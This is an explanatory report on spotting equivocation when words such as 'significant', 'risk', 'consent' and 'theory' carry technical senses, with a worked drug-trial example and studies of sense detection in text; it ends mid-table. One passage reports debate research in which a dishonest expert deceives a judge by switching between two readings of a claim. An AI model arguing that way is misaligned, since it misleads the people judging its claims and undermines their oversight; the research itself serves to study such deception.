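# Detecting equivocation when one word has several technical meanings

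## What equivocation between technical meanings is

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses, or meanings, within an argument whose conclusion follows only if the two are the same. Logicians since Aristotle have listed it among the fallacies, arguments that seem better than they are, and most of their stock examples play on everyday words. The cases that careful readers miss often involve a technical sense, a meaning that a profession, a discipline, a law or a single document has fixed for its own use of an ordinary word. The usual sense is the one most readers would assume without a special definition.

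An epidemiologist uses "risk" to mean the probability that a person develops a disease over a stated period. A portfolio manager often uses it to mean how much returns vary, gains included. In conversation it means danger. "Consent", "theory" and "significant" also have different meanings in different settings. These words don't cause much trouble among people who share a definition, but they do when an argument takes one premise from statisticians and the next from doctors, because nothing in the text marks the change in meaning. According to Hansen (2024), in *Notes to Fallacies*, the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately included in his logic textbook a 50-page appendix on 30 or more terms that he considered especially prone to ambiguous use.

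### Related senses, unrelated senses and blurred edges

A word can be unclear in several ways, and only some of them make equivocation possible. In homonymy, one spelling has unrelated meanings. *Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) gives the example of "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a business that lends money. In polysemy, the meanings are related. Aristotle's example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), is "healthy". A healthy dog is in good health, while a healthy diet promotes good health. "Dogs are healthy pets" could therefore mean that dogs are in good health or that they are good for their owners' health.

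Vagueness differs from ambiguity. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that "tall" picks out a single property, but there is no particular height at which a person becomes tall. A reader has to choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word, but knows what a vague word means and has to decide whether it applies to a borderline case. Many words are both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader who has settled on emotional harm will still meet borderline cases. A word also isn't ambiguous just because it is general. "Uncle" has one meaning, even though it covers both a mother's brother and a father's brother.

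A word's technical senses are usually related to its ordinary sense (polysemy), because a community tends to borrow a word that already means something close to what it needs. This makes a shift between senses harder to notice than a shift between unrelated meanings, such as the animal and the cricket bat. For example, "significant" suggests a finding that deserves attention in both statistics and newspapers, so a reader can move from one sense to the other without realizing it.

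### Four terms where the argument needs three

A syllogism connects two terms by way of a third, the middle term, which occurs in both premises and drops out of the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates equivocation with a short one, given here with its premises in the opposite order:

1. Happiness is the end of life.
2. The end of life is death.
3. Therefore happiness is death.

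In the first line "the end of life" means life's purpose, and in the second it means the moment at which life stops. The argument appears to have three terms but has four: happiness, purpose, stopping and death. Nothing links purpose to stopping, so the premises have no term in common. Logicians call this the fallacy of four terms. The quickest way to expose it is to write out each sense in full, because the argument then no longer looks valid.

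However, an ambiguous middle term is not enough to make an argument equivocal. In *On Equivocation*, Stoneham (2003) imagines a biology teacher who argues that bats are mammals, that bats fly, and that some mammals therefore fly. "Bat" is ambiguous and occurs twice, but the argument is good because both premises are reasonable on a uniform reading, one that gives the word the same sense at every occurrence (here, the animal). If the second premise were that bats have handles, the argument would fail, because no uniform reading would make both premises reasonable.

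Stoneham concludes that equivocation is a failure of evidence, not of logic. The equivocator means the word in one sense throughout, which makes the argument valid, but has no good reason to believe both premises in that sense. On this account, a speaker who switches senses argues invalidly but does not equivocate. Most textbooks would call both cases equivocation. Someone checking an argument can do the same, because the proper defence in either case is to give reasons for every premise under one reading.

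The account is most useful for arguments that do not look absurd. Stoneham adapts one from the philosopher Nigel Warburton: equality between people is impossible because individuals differ, socialism presupposes equality, so socialism is mistaken. "Equality" might mean uniform outcomes or equal treatment. To tell whether the argument equivocates, one has to ask why the speaker believes each premise and check whether the two sets of reasons concern the same thing, because the wording alone does not settle it.

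### The general form

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of research at the AI company OpenAI in late 2019, reduced the pattern to a few symbols. They were studying debates in which two experts argue before a judge who lacks their knowledge, and they found that a dishonest expert could exploit a claim with two readings. Call the claim X and the desired conclusion Y. The argument runs:

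1. X.
2. If X, then Y.
3. Therefore Y.

On one reading, X1, the claim is true but does not imply Y. On the other, X2, it implies Y but is false. The arguer uses X1 to defend the claim and switches to X2 when a critic attacks the inference to Y. Each defence succeeds, but neither reading supports the whole argument. This can happen without dishonesty. Two colleagues who each check one line, and assume the sense that makes that line true, will produce the same result.

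 The deliberate version resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under challenge.

The same error can occur when no word changes its sense. An example is the argument that all bachelors are necessarily unmarried, John is a bachelor, and so John is necessarily unmarried. If the first premise means that nobody could be a married bachelor, it is true, but the conclusion does not follow. The conclusion does follow if the premise means that each man who is now a bachelor could never have married, but on that reading the premise is false. A list of word meanings would not catch this ambiguity because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it comes from the structure of the sentence, specifically how much of it "necessarily" governs.

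### A significant result that is not worth prescribing

Suppose that a trial gives a new drug to 10,000 patients and a placebo to another 10,000. At the end, average systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is 0.5 mmHg lower in the drug group. Individual readings have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg in both groups. The standard error, which measures how far the difference between the averages would typically stray by chance, is

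15 × √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.21 mmHg.

Dividing 0.5 by the unrounded standard error gives z ≈ 2.36, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.018. If the drug had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in about 18 of 1,000 trials. The p-value is below the customary threshold of 0.05, so the result is statistically significant.

It is also tiny. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.92 mmHg, so even its upper end falls short of a single millimetre of mercury. For scale, a meta-analysis described in *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* found that lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg cut the risk of major cardiovascular events by 20%. Another, of 48 trials with 344,716 participants, put the benefit of a 5 mmHg reduction at about 10%, according to the *Update of the clinical guideline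 for hypertension diagnosis and treatment in Iran*. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, 0.5 mmHg is worth about 1%. A patient with a 10% chance of a heart attack or stroke over the coming decade would then have a 9.9% chance. Few doctors would prescribe a daily tablet for that. (A health ministry weighing a nearly free measure for a whole population might take a different view, which is a reminder that "clinically significant" is vague even after one has separated it from the statistical sense.)

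Someone might argue that the reduction was significant, that a drug which produces a significant reduction is worth prescribing, and that this drug is therefore worth prescribing.

| Sense of "significant" | "The reduction was significant" | "A drug that produces a significant reduction is worth prescribing" | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical in both premises | True | False | Yes, but from a false premise |
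| Clinical in both premises | False | True | Yes, but from a false premise |
| Statistical, then clinical | True | True | No |

Both premises are true only on the mixed reading, which gives the argument four terms. Adding the premise that every statistically significant reduction is clinically significant would make it valid, but the trial itself is a counterexample to that premise. Statistical significance depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the effect, so the same 0.5 mmHg reduction in a trial with 1,000 patients per group would give z ≈ 0.75 and p ≈ 0.46. Tromovitch (2015), in *The Lay Public's Misinterpretation of the Meaning of 'Significant'*, uses the same arithmetic to show this for a half-point difference in IQ between the two sides of a stadium. *The ASA Statement on p values*, from the American Statistical Association, warns against the inference in its fifth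 principle, which states that statistical significance does not measure an effect's size or importance.

Sometimes the ambiguity does no harm. The Iranian guideline also reports that each 10 mmHg reduction "significantly decreased" major cardiovascular disease, by 17 to 23%. An effect of that size supports treatment whichever sense "significantly" has here.

### Three failures that can look alike

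A usual-sense error occurs when a reader takes a word in its usual sense although the source uses it in a technical one. The trial's abstract reports that the drug "significantly lowered systolic blood pressure (p = 0.018)", and a reader tells a patient that the drug lowers blood pressure a great deal. The source makes the intended sense clear, but the reader misses it. This error can occur in a single sentence, without any argument.

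Tromovitch's survey suggests how common this is. He asked 1,103 American adults what scientists mean by a "significant" finding, using three versions of the question, and only 5.8% gave a reasonably correct answer. On the multiple-choice version, 8.5% were right, compared with the roughly 17% expected from random guessing, and half chose an answer that matched the word's usual sense. The survey concerns a true technical meaning, but it shows how people define the word, not what they infer from it. The word is also not the only cause of exaggerated impressions of research. *A Practical Significance Bias in Laypeople's Evaluation of Scientific Findings* reports two online studies with 800 participants in all. People who read about an intervention without learning the size of its effect endorsed it more often than people who learned that the effect was small, and about as often as people who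 learned that it was large.

Ambiguity collapse is settling on one of several legitimate senses of a word without saying so. Suppose a hospital committee of statisticians and physicians asks whether a trial found "a significant benefit". A plain yes or no would be a poor answer because the question allows both the statistical and the clinical sense. A useful reply would say that the difference is probably not due to chance but is too small to matter to a patient. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who introduced the term, exclude cases where a word clearly has one correct sense, which distinguishes collapse from the usual-sense error. They apply the term to vague words as well as ambiguous ones. They are mainly concerned with contested terms such as "hate speech", which matter most when a model has to apply a written rule.

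Equivocation requires an argument in which a word changes meaning between steps. For example, a memo might cite a trial to claim that a drug's benefit was significant, cite a treatment policy to claim that doctors should prescribe drugs with significant benefits, and then recommend the drug. "Significant" means statistically significant in the first claim and clinically significant in the second, so the recommendation doesn't follow. Both claims match their sources, so a reviewer who only checks each claim against its source will miss the error.

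All three failures can end in the same bad prescription, so the conclusion alone does not show which one occurred. A reader who believes throughout that "significant" means large might reason that the drug had a large effect, that drugs with large effects are worth prescribing, and therefore that this drug is worth prescribing. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. Stoneham would still call it equivocation, because the evidence supports that premise only in the statistical sense of "significant". Distinguishing the three failures is useful in practice because they call for different tests. Supplying the source's definition should correct a usual-sense error. Comparing the answer with the full set of senses the question allows reveals collapse. An equivocating writer may know both definitions, so the test for equivocation is to hold one sense fixed through the whole argument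 and check whether the conclusion is still supported.

### Why language models are exposed

A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of existing text. That body includes trial reports, treatment guidelines, contracts and newspapers, which use "significant" in its technical senses as well as its usual one. A statistician reading a statistics journal can use the setting to infer which sense is meant, but a model may be given a paragraph without that context.

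In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) explain that the paragraph alone can be insufficient because writers leave out what they expect their readers to know. One distribution agreement in their study defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. A clause elsewhere obliges the distributor to report anyone who uses the Trademarks without permission. Whether that duty extends to a confusingly similar name missing from the list depends on the definition, but nothing in the clause shows that the word is narrower than usual. Many systems search a long document and pass only a few extracts to the model. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval experiments on contracts, those extracts included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

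That figure concerns missing definitions and bears most directly on the usual-sense error. Applying it to equivocation is an inference, though a fairly natural one, because a system that gathers extracts from several documents can place two technical senses side by side without either definition.

Stating a definition may not be enough either. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), the experimenters told a model to use the word "letter" for the concept that "mouse" normally expresses. When a sentence using "mouse" in the ordinary way came after the instruction, the model's preferred completion reverted from "letter" to "mouse". The redefinition was artificial, and a real technical sense has the advantage of appearing in the training text. Still, the situation is similar in long documents, which often define a term once and then use it loosely.

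Collapse can also occur because a model cannot produce every valid reading of a question. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the valid answers a question has in the world from those a particular model can produce, and finds that larger, more capable models tend to produce more of the valid answers. A model that can produce only the statistical reading of the committee's question cannot warn anyone about the clinical one, while a model that can produce both but answers only "yes" has chosen a reading on the committee's behalf.

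## Finding the words that communities use differently

An argument can shift between two communities' senses of a word only if both communities use it, so a search for such words has to compare senses as well as frequencies. *DeepConnect* (2026) describes a tool for researchers from different fields that arranges terms along a line by how much more often one field uses each term than the other. The designers tell users to be careful with terms near the ends and treat terms in the middle as common ground. "Significant" would probably land near the middle in a comparison of statistics and medicine, because both fields use it constantly, though in different senses. The tool also shows example sentences for each term, but a user would have to suspect the word before looking it up.

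### Sorting occurrences into senses

Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Characterizing English Variation across Social Media Communities with BERT*, compared language use across 474 communities on the discussion site Reddit. They collected 80,000 comments from each community, all written in May and June 2019. Equal sample sizes keep the biggest communities from dominating the result.

They then converted each occurrence of a word into an embedding, the list of numbers by which a model represents a word or passage. Older models give a word the same embedding wherever it appears. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes a new one for each occurrence from the text around it. In a forum about programming careers, "python" appears near "HTML" and "Javascript". In a forum about the space game Elite Dangerous it is a type of ship and appears near "passenger cabins", so its embeddings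 there are different. (Similar embeddings are only a rough sign of similar meaning, and how rough depends on which layer of the model they come from.)

The next step groups the embeddings into clusters. Lucy and Bamman used k-means, which places k centres among the embeddings, assigns every occurrence to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle. Someone still has to choose k. More clusters always fit the data more closely, and the closest fit of all would give every occurrence its own cluster. They therefore chose the k that minimised

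RSS(k) + γk,

where RSS(k) is the total squared distance between occurrences and their centres, and γ is a penalty for each extra cluster. They built the clusters from 500 occurrences of each word and assigned the remaining occurrences to the nearest one.

The clusters are called induced senses because they come from the text and not from a dictionary. This helps with senses that few dictionaries list, such as "python" the spaceship. But a cluster has no definition attached, so someone has to read sentences from it to find out which sense it represents, if any.

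### Comparing two communities

Suppose that the clusters for "significant" correspond neatly to a statistical sense and a clinical one. Statisticians use the statistical sense 90% of the time and the clinical sense 10% of the time, while doctors use them 20% and 80% of the time. The two distributions are P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.2, 0.8), and their average is M = (0.55, 0.45). The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far each distribution is from the average:

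JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

For the statisticians, the sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.422. For the doctors, it is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.55) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.45) ≈ 0.372. The divergence is the average of these two sums, about 0.40 bits. It ranges from 0, when the communities use the senses in identical proportions, to 1, when they share no senses.

A guessing game helps explain the number. A coin toss selects statisticians or doctors, and the player must guess which from the sense of "significant" in one of that group's uses of the word, drawn at random. The player starts with one bit of uncertainty, and learning the sense removes 0.40 bits of it on average. A player who always guesses "statistician" for the statistical sense and "doctor" for the clinical one will be right 85% of the time.

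For someone worried about equivocation, how often a statistician's use and a doctor's use would clash may matter more than the divergence. The chance that a random use from each community differs in sense is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A low divergence doesn't show that a word is safe. If both communities used each sense half the time, the divergence would be zero, but two random uses would still clash half the time.

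A high divergence doesn't show that a word is dangerous either, because small samples can produce one by chance. With ten clusters and 20 occurrences from each community, the divergence would average roughly 0.16 bits even if the communities used the word identically. Shuffling the community labels many times shows how often chance alone produces a score as high as the real one.

Differences in topic are harder to deal with because an embedding reflects the whole context. The clustering may put "a significant loss of blood" and "a significant loss of habitat" in different clusters, although "significant" means "large" in both. The divergence between doctors and ecologists would then be misleadingly high. Larger samples won't help, because the difference in context is real. The practical test is to write a definition that fits the sentences in one cluster and try it on the other. If it fits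 both, the clusters differ in topic, not sense.

Another reason Lucy and Bamman avoided Jensen-Shannon divergence was that it gave high scores to common words that were not distinctive when they tried it on word frequencies. In a forum about difficult mothers-in-law, "husband" and "she" were among the ten highest-scoring words. They switched to a score that is higher when a word or sense is more specific to one community, and checked it against glossaries that members of 57 communities had written for newcomers. Of the glossary words that had a sense score, 31% were in the top 2% of all scored words. High-scoring words included "flu" in a forum about the ketogenic diet, where it refers to the symptoms of starting the diet, and "nap" in a libertarian forum, where it stands for the non-aggression principle.

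The methods sometimes merged separate senses and sometimes split a single one. People in a forum for the childless by choice call children "spawn", but the clustering grouped these uses with the video-game sense, in which characters and items "spawn" when they first appear. A second method split "rep", a repetition of an exercise, into two large senses when bodybuilders were using only one. These are real community senses, and some have written local definitions, but most are slang or names from games. Academic writing is a closer match to the technical senses in this report.

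### Which fields specialise in senses

*Words as Gatekeepers* (2022), by Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, is the largest comparison of academic fields. It covers 12 million English abstracts published from 2000 to 2019, from 293 subfields in 19 fields. The researchers took about 50,000 abstracts from each subfield where they could, and added 24 million Wikipedia paragraphs to represent more general writing.

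"Words as Gatekeepers" identifies a word's senses from its substitutes instead of clustering embeddings. For each of 4,407 widely used words, ScholarBERT, a model trained on academic text, predicted five possible replacements in each of 1,000 occurrences. The paper then links substitutes that the model tended to predict together into a network and treats each group in the network as a sense. For "bass", the names of other fish would form one group and musical words another. Every remaining occurrence of the word is assigned to the sense whose substitutes best match its own. The substitutes also give the reader some idea of what each sense is, which a k-means cluster does not. The choice between the two approaches may not matter much for the final scores, since the results correlated at 0.92 when Lucy and Bamman tried both on Reddit. Their substitute method took about 48 times as long to assign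 occurrences to senses.

The specificity score for a sense s in a subfield f is

log[P(s|f) / P(s)] / −log P(s,f).

The numerator compares how common the sense is in the subfield with how common it is overall, and the denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. Suppose a sense accounts for 1 in 1,000 words overall and 1 in 100 in a subfield that supplies 1% of the text. The sense is then ten times as common in the subfield as it is overall. The chance that a random word both has this sense and comes from this subfield is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the score is log 10 / −log 0.0001 = 0.25. A score of 0 means that the sense is equally common in the subfield and elsewhere.

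Lucy and colleagues calculated the score once for each word, ignoring its senses, and again for each sense. Some words look specialised only when their senses are scored separately.

| Subfield | Word | Score for the word | Score for its main sense there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | power | −0.016 | 0.186 |
| Monetary economics | liquid | 0.002 | 0.196 |
| Monetary economics | interest | 0.200 | 0.382 |
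| Computer security | key | 0.179 | 0.320 |
| Stereochemistry | attack | −0.044 | 0.184 |
| Stereochemistry | title | 0.048 | 0.264 |

"Power" is slightly rarer in pure mathematics than elsewhere, so a frequency count would miss it. "Attack" is also rarer than average in stereochemistry, where it refers to the addition of atoms or molecules in a reaction. "Bias" had a distinctive sense in at least four subfields. Its top substitute was "skew" in statistics, "charge" in optoelectronics, "preference" in cognitive psychology and "error" in climatology.

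In the last row of the table, "title" scores high because chemists often write "the title compound", meaning the compound named in the title of the paper. The word has its usual sense in this phrase, so a high score doesn't always indicate a different meaning.

Lucy and colleagues checked their scores against Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary that labels some definitions by field. They took 11,548 pairs of a word and a subfield in which Wiktionary gave the word a specialised definition, and measured what share of these pairs scored above each possible cutoff. The area under the resulting curve was 0.0675 for sense scores and 0.0434 for word scores, so sense scores recovered noticeably more of the pairs. (These areas are not AUROCs, so 0.5 has no special meaning.) The researchers did not measure how many high-scoring words were false alarms, because a specialised sense missing from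 Wiktionary may still be real.

Biologists stand out for their distinctive vocabulary. Scores for subfields of mathematics, technology, physics and economics rose the most when the researchers counted senses as well as words, which means that these subfields often give common words a specialised meaning. Having distinctive words did not correlate significantly with having distinctive senses. An outsider will often look up an obviously unfamiliar word in a biology text, but may read "interest" or "liquid" in an economics text without noticing that it has a specialised meaning.

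In 13 of the 19 fields studied, articles with a larger share of specialised senses were cited by a narrower range of subfields, after allowing for factors such as the number of authors and references. Philosophy showed the opposite pattern, and the other five fields showed no clear relationship. The result in the 13 fields is consistent with specialised senses putting outsiders off, but a narrow topic could produce the same result. The study did not test whether anyone misread an abstract.

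### Words that confuse software projects

Software engineers have a practical reason to look for these words. Before a company builds a surgical robot, an analyst interviews surgeons and mechanical engineers about what the robot should do. If they understand a word differently, the misunderstanding can end up in the specification. Ferrari and Gnesi (2017), in *Detecting domain-specific ambiguities*, studied how the meanings of common computer-science words, such as "system" and "interface", change when other fields use them. Their study did not cover words that the surgeons might introduce.

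In *An NLP Approach for Cross-domain Ambiguity Detection in Requirements Engineering*, Ferrari and Esuli collected up to 10,000 Wikipedia pages for each of five fields: computer science, electronic engineering, mechanical engineering, medicine and sport. They trained a separate model for each field, which gave every word a single embedding in that field. To score a word, they compared the 100 words most similar to it in one field with the 100 most similar in another. The less the two lists overlapped, the higher the word's ambiguity score. For "argument", the computer science list included "proposition" and "predicate", while the medical list included "opinion" and "criticism".

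They tested the scores on seven imaginary projects. For each, they chose the ten highest-scoring words and ten lower-ranked words, then asked people to read sentences from the different fields and rate how much each word's meaning varied. For pairs with one word from each group, they counted how often the raters also found the high-scoring word more variable. The method was right 63% of the time on average when the two authors did the rating and 49% when crowd workers did, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result was 88%, for a heart monitor, and the worst was 17%, for a rehabilitation machine that involved all five fields.

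Neither group of raters is a good standard. The authors were judging their own method, and one of them had already seen the ranking. Pairs of crowd workers gave the same rating only 29% of the time, and workers judged that "arm" meant almost the same thing in a sentence about ARM processors and one about an injection. These are true technical senses, but measuring how well the method detects them would require raters who know the fields.

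The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. "Consequence" got a high score because engineers and doctors write about different consequences, although they use the word in the same sense. "Michael" got the highest score for a social network for athletes because the name refers to different people in each field. The raters found that the meaning of "law" varied, but it got a low score. Writers in both computer science and electronic engineering use it for mathematical or physical laws as well as for law enforcement, so the word had similar neighbours in the two fields. In the same way, two communities that each divide their use equally between the same two senses have a divergence of zero.

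*Cross-Domain Ambiguity Detection using Linear Transformation of Word Embedding Spaces* (Jain, Malhotra and colleagues, 2019) proposed a remedy for the "Michael" problem. Separately trained models arrange their embeddings along different axes, so one can't compare the numbers directly. But if most words mean the same thing in both fields, one can rotate one set of embeddings until most words line up with their counterparts. A word that remains far from its counterpart has probably changed meaning. "Michael" stays close to its counterpart because a first name is used in much the same way in every field, and it dropped to the bottom of the ranking. "Mouse" and "compression" came top for a disease-prediction program, which seems right, but "kingdom" came first for the rehabilitation machine, perhaps because it appears in "United Kingdom". Jain and colleagues did not compare their rankings with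 human judgements.

### The jingle fallacy in psychology

Psychologists have worried about shared names for more than a century. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they have the same name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two tests measure different things because their names differ. According to *Beyond redundancy*, recent work has concentrated on jangle fallacies, partly because standard statistical tools are good at detecting tests that duplicate each other.

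People may also notice jangle more easily. In *Beyond Text* (2025), experts described having to hunt for other fields' terms for things they already knew. A researcher who doesn't know the other field's term can see that the search failed, whereas searching with a word that means something else in that field returns plenty of results and no sign that they are about a different concept.

In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) searched for both fallacies in a public collection of 459 personality scales. A scale is a set of short statements, such as "leave a mess in my room", that people rate as true or untrue of themselves. Wulff and Mata represented each scale by the average of its statements' embeddings, and embedded its name separately. They counted two scales as a candidate jingle fallacy when their names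 were very similar but their statements were not.

They found 340 candidates. One is a pair of scales that are both called "orderliness". The first is about tidiness, while the second is about attachment to routine and includes the statement "dislike routine". Someone who cited a finding that people who score high on one scale do well at a job, and then used the other scale to test for orderliness, would be equivocating, even if every number in the argument was correct.

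Only 5.9% of the candidates, or about 20, involve two scales for the same construct. The rest have similar names, such as "organization" and "orderliness". The total depends on where one draws the line between similar and dissimilar, and Wulff and Mata describe their thresholds as arbitrary but principled. To check the embeddings, Wulff and Mata used them to predict how strongly people's scores on different scales would correlate. For data the model had not seen in training, the predicted correlations correlated with the actual ones at about 0.63, which is good enough to produce a list worth investigating but not to settle a particular case.

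Psychologists can settle many cases with evidence other than wording. If two tests called "orderliness" measure the same trait, they should have similar correlations with outside measures, such as grades or punctuality. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends stating in advance which of these correlations should match and which should differ. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* suggests looking for studies with the same specifications but different results. These checks only work for words that name something measurable, so they can't distinguish two definitions of "consent".

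### Writing a sense inventory

For most words, the next step after finding a candidate is to write a sense inventory, a list of the word's senses with a source and scope for each. Each entry should quote the source's definition, because a writer who paraphrases it can slip back into the usual sense. It should also include who uses the definition, for what purpose and as of what date. Before 2009, for example, the Australian and New Zealand risk-management standard defined risk as the chance of something happening that would affect objectives, but the international standard that replaced it defines risk differently. The entry should also describe a case that distinguishes the sense from each of the others.

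Dictionaries are a reasonable starting point, but they miss many technical terms and senses. In the mid-1990s, Losee and Haas found in *Sublanguage Terms* that a biology dictionary gave two technical senses of "linear", for a long, narrow leaf and for a row of pollen grains, while a general dictionary listed only the leaf. In an earlier study by Haas, computing dictionaries covered from 20% to 78% of the technical terms in a set of abstracts. Laws, standards, textbooks and the definitions section of a contract are often better sources.

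The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent in Article 4(11) as "any freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation defines informed consent as "a subject's free and voluntary expression of his or her willingness to participate", and normally requires a signature. For ordinary treatment, guidance from Britain's National Health Service requires consent to be voluntary, informed and given by someone capable of making the decision, but holding out an arm for a blood test can be enough. Both EU definitions require agreement to be free, but the standards differ. In Opinion 3/2019, the European Data Protection Board advised that a trial participant in poor health can give valid consent to the trial without consenting "freely" under the GDPR, because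 the investigator has so much more power.

Epidemiologists use "risk" to mean only a probability, but Article 3(2) of the EU's AI Act defines it as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that ...". ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and notes that the effect can be positive.

Statistical significance depends only on the p-value, but clinical significance needs a separate standard. A common standard is the minimal clinically important difference, which Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt introduced in 1989. It is the smallest "difference in score in the domain of interest which patients perceive as beneficial" and which would justify changing their treatment if side effects and costs allowed. US regulators use "significant" in a third sense. Under Executive Order 12866 (1993), a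 regulation can count as significant if it may have "an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more".

In conversation, "theory" often means a guess, which is why "evolution is only a theory" can sound like an objection. The US National Academy of Sciences defines a scientific theory as "a well-substantiated explanation of some aspect of the natural world". In mathematical logic, a theory is a set of sentences in a formal language, and it doesn't have to explain anything or be supported by evidence. David Marker's textbook on model theory uses this definition, while Herbert Enderton's introduction to logic also requires the set to contain every sentence that follows from it.

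The table gives a case for each pair of these technical senses. It leaves out the everyday senses, which are mostly too vague for a firm judgment.

| Claim | Case | True in this sense | False in this sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She consented" | A patient holds out an arm for a blood test | NHS treatment | Clinical Trials Regulation |
| "She consented" | The same patient, whom nobody has asked about the use of her data | NHS treatment | GDPR |
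| "She consented" | A seriously ill patient signs up for a trial after a full explanation | Clinical Trials Regulation | GDPR, on the Board's advice |
| "The risk of infection fell" | A vaccine makes an infection milder but no rarer | AI Act | Epidemiology |
| "There is a risk of injury" | A dose is certain to injure everyone who receives it | Epidemiology | ISO 31000 |
| "There is a risk" | A product may sell much better than planned | ISO 31000 | AI Act |
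| "The effect was significant" | With eight patients per group, a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 mmHg (p ≈ 0.2) | Clinical | Statistical |
| "The change is significant" | A rule makes insurers spend $150 million a year on a drug that lowers blood pressure by 0.5 mmHg | Regulatory | Clinical |
| "The change is significant" | A new form saves ten seconds (p = 0.01), worth $2 million a year nationally | Statistical | Regulatory |
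| "This is a theory" | Darwin's account of natural selection, in ordinary English | National Academy of Sciences | Marker |
| "This is a theory" | The axioms that define a group in algebra, and nothing else | Marker | Enderton |
| "This is a theory" | Those axioms together with everything that follows from them | Enderton | National Academy of Sciences |

An injury that is certain to happen shows why it helps to look for examples as well as comparing definitions. In epidemiology, its probability of 100% is the highest possible risk, but under ISO 31000 it is not a risk because there is no uncertainty about the outcome. This conflict is easy to miss from the definitions alone, which seem to differ mainly in breadth.

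### How finely to divide senses

An inventory should list two definitions as separate senses when the difference between them could change a conclusion someone might draw. Disagreement alone is not enough, because almost any two definitions disagree about something. Consent to treatment and consent to a trial pass this test, because a hospital that treated an outstretched arm as agreement to take part in research would be making a serious mistake. The difference between Marker's and Enderton's definitions of "theory" rarely matters outside logic, so a general inventory can put them in one entry with a note. An inventory for checking proofs should keep them separate, because "every theory contains its own consequences" is true on Enderton's definition and false on Marker's.

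People still have to make this judgement when they use software. Lucy and colleagues' program had a setting that controlled how finely it divided words into senses. Moving it from coarsest to finest raised the area under the Wiktionary curve from 0.0550 to 0.0697, but they warned that some of the extra senses could be spurious. Wulff and Mata faced a similar trade-off when they regrouped the personality scales and renamed the groups. Reducing the number of names from 150 to 68 lowered the number of jangle fallacies from 18 to 13 but raised the number of jingle fallacies from 136 to 215, because each name had to cover more kinds of test. Both versions still had fewer than half as many fallacies as the original names.

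It is usually easiest to start with a few broad senses and split one only when an argument depends on the difference. Very fine distinctions also make it harder for people and models to label a word consistently.

### Words whose meaning is in dispute

People disagree about how some words should be defined. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas such as democracy and art "essentially contested concepts". "Consent" is partly like this, because philosophers disagree about whether it is a state of mind or something a person has to communicate. The GDPR settles the question only for data protection.

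An inventory can record such a dispute without deciding it, by listing each definition with the people who defend it. Merging the definitions would mean taking a side. Wulff and Mata argue in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (2025) that a decision to keep, merge or drop a concept is rarely neutral, and that communities may have good reasons for keeping their concepts separate. Their example is stress, which can mean either how stressed a person feels or the body's release of the hormone cortisol. The two are close in meaning, and a model may place them close together, but someone can have one without the other.

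Translating all definitions into one community's vocabulary can also distort their meaning. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that historians sometimes have to set aside modern ideas to understand an older scientific claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains. An entry for an old or unfamiliar sense may therefore need a few of the community's own sentences alongside the definition.

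A speaker who uses a contested word in the same sense throughout an argument is not equivocating. For example, someone might argue that a sleeping patient cannot consent, always using "consent" to mean a communicated act. A critic who thinks that consent is a state of mind, and that the patient decided before falling asleep, should reject the premise rather than accuse the speaker of switching meanings.

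## Deciding which meaning a word has in a passage

Once an inventory lists a word's senses, someone has to decide which sense each occurrence has. Researchers use two standard versions of this task. In word sense disambiguation, a person or model reads a passage with one word marked and picks its sense from a list. In word-in-context, which Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados introduced in 2019, the person or model reads two passages containing the same word and decides, without a list of senses, whether it has the same sense in both.

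Suppose a report on the blood-pressure drug contains "significant" five times, and the inventory lists a statistical sense, a clinical sense and the usual sense, "large or important".

| | Passage | Disambiguation | Same sense as in passage 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The drug produced a significant reduction (p = 0.018)." | Statistical | – |
| 2 | "A tablet with side effects must offer each patient a significant benefit." | Clinical | No |
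| 3 | "A significant share of the participants were over 70." | Usual | No |
| 4 | "The reduction was not significant among women (p = 0.21)." | Statistical | Yes |
| 5 | "Given this significant benefit, we recommend the drug." | Unclear | Unclear |

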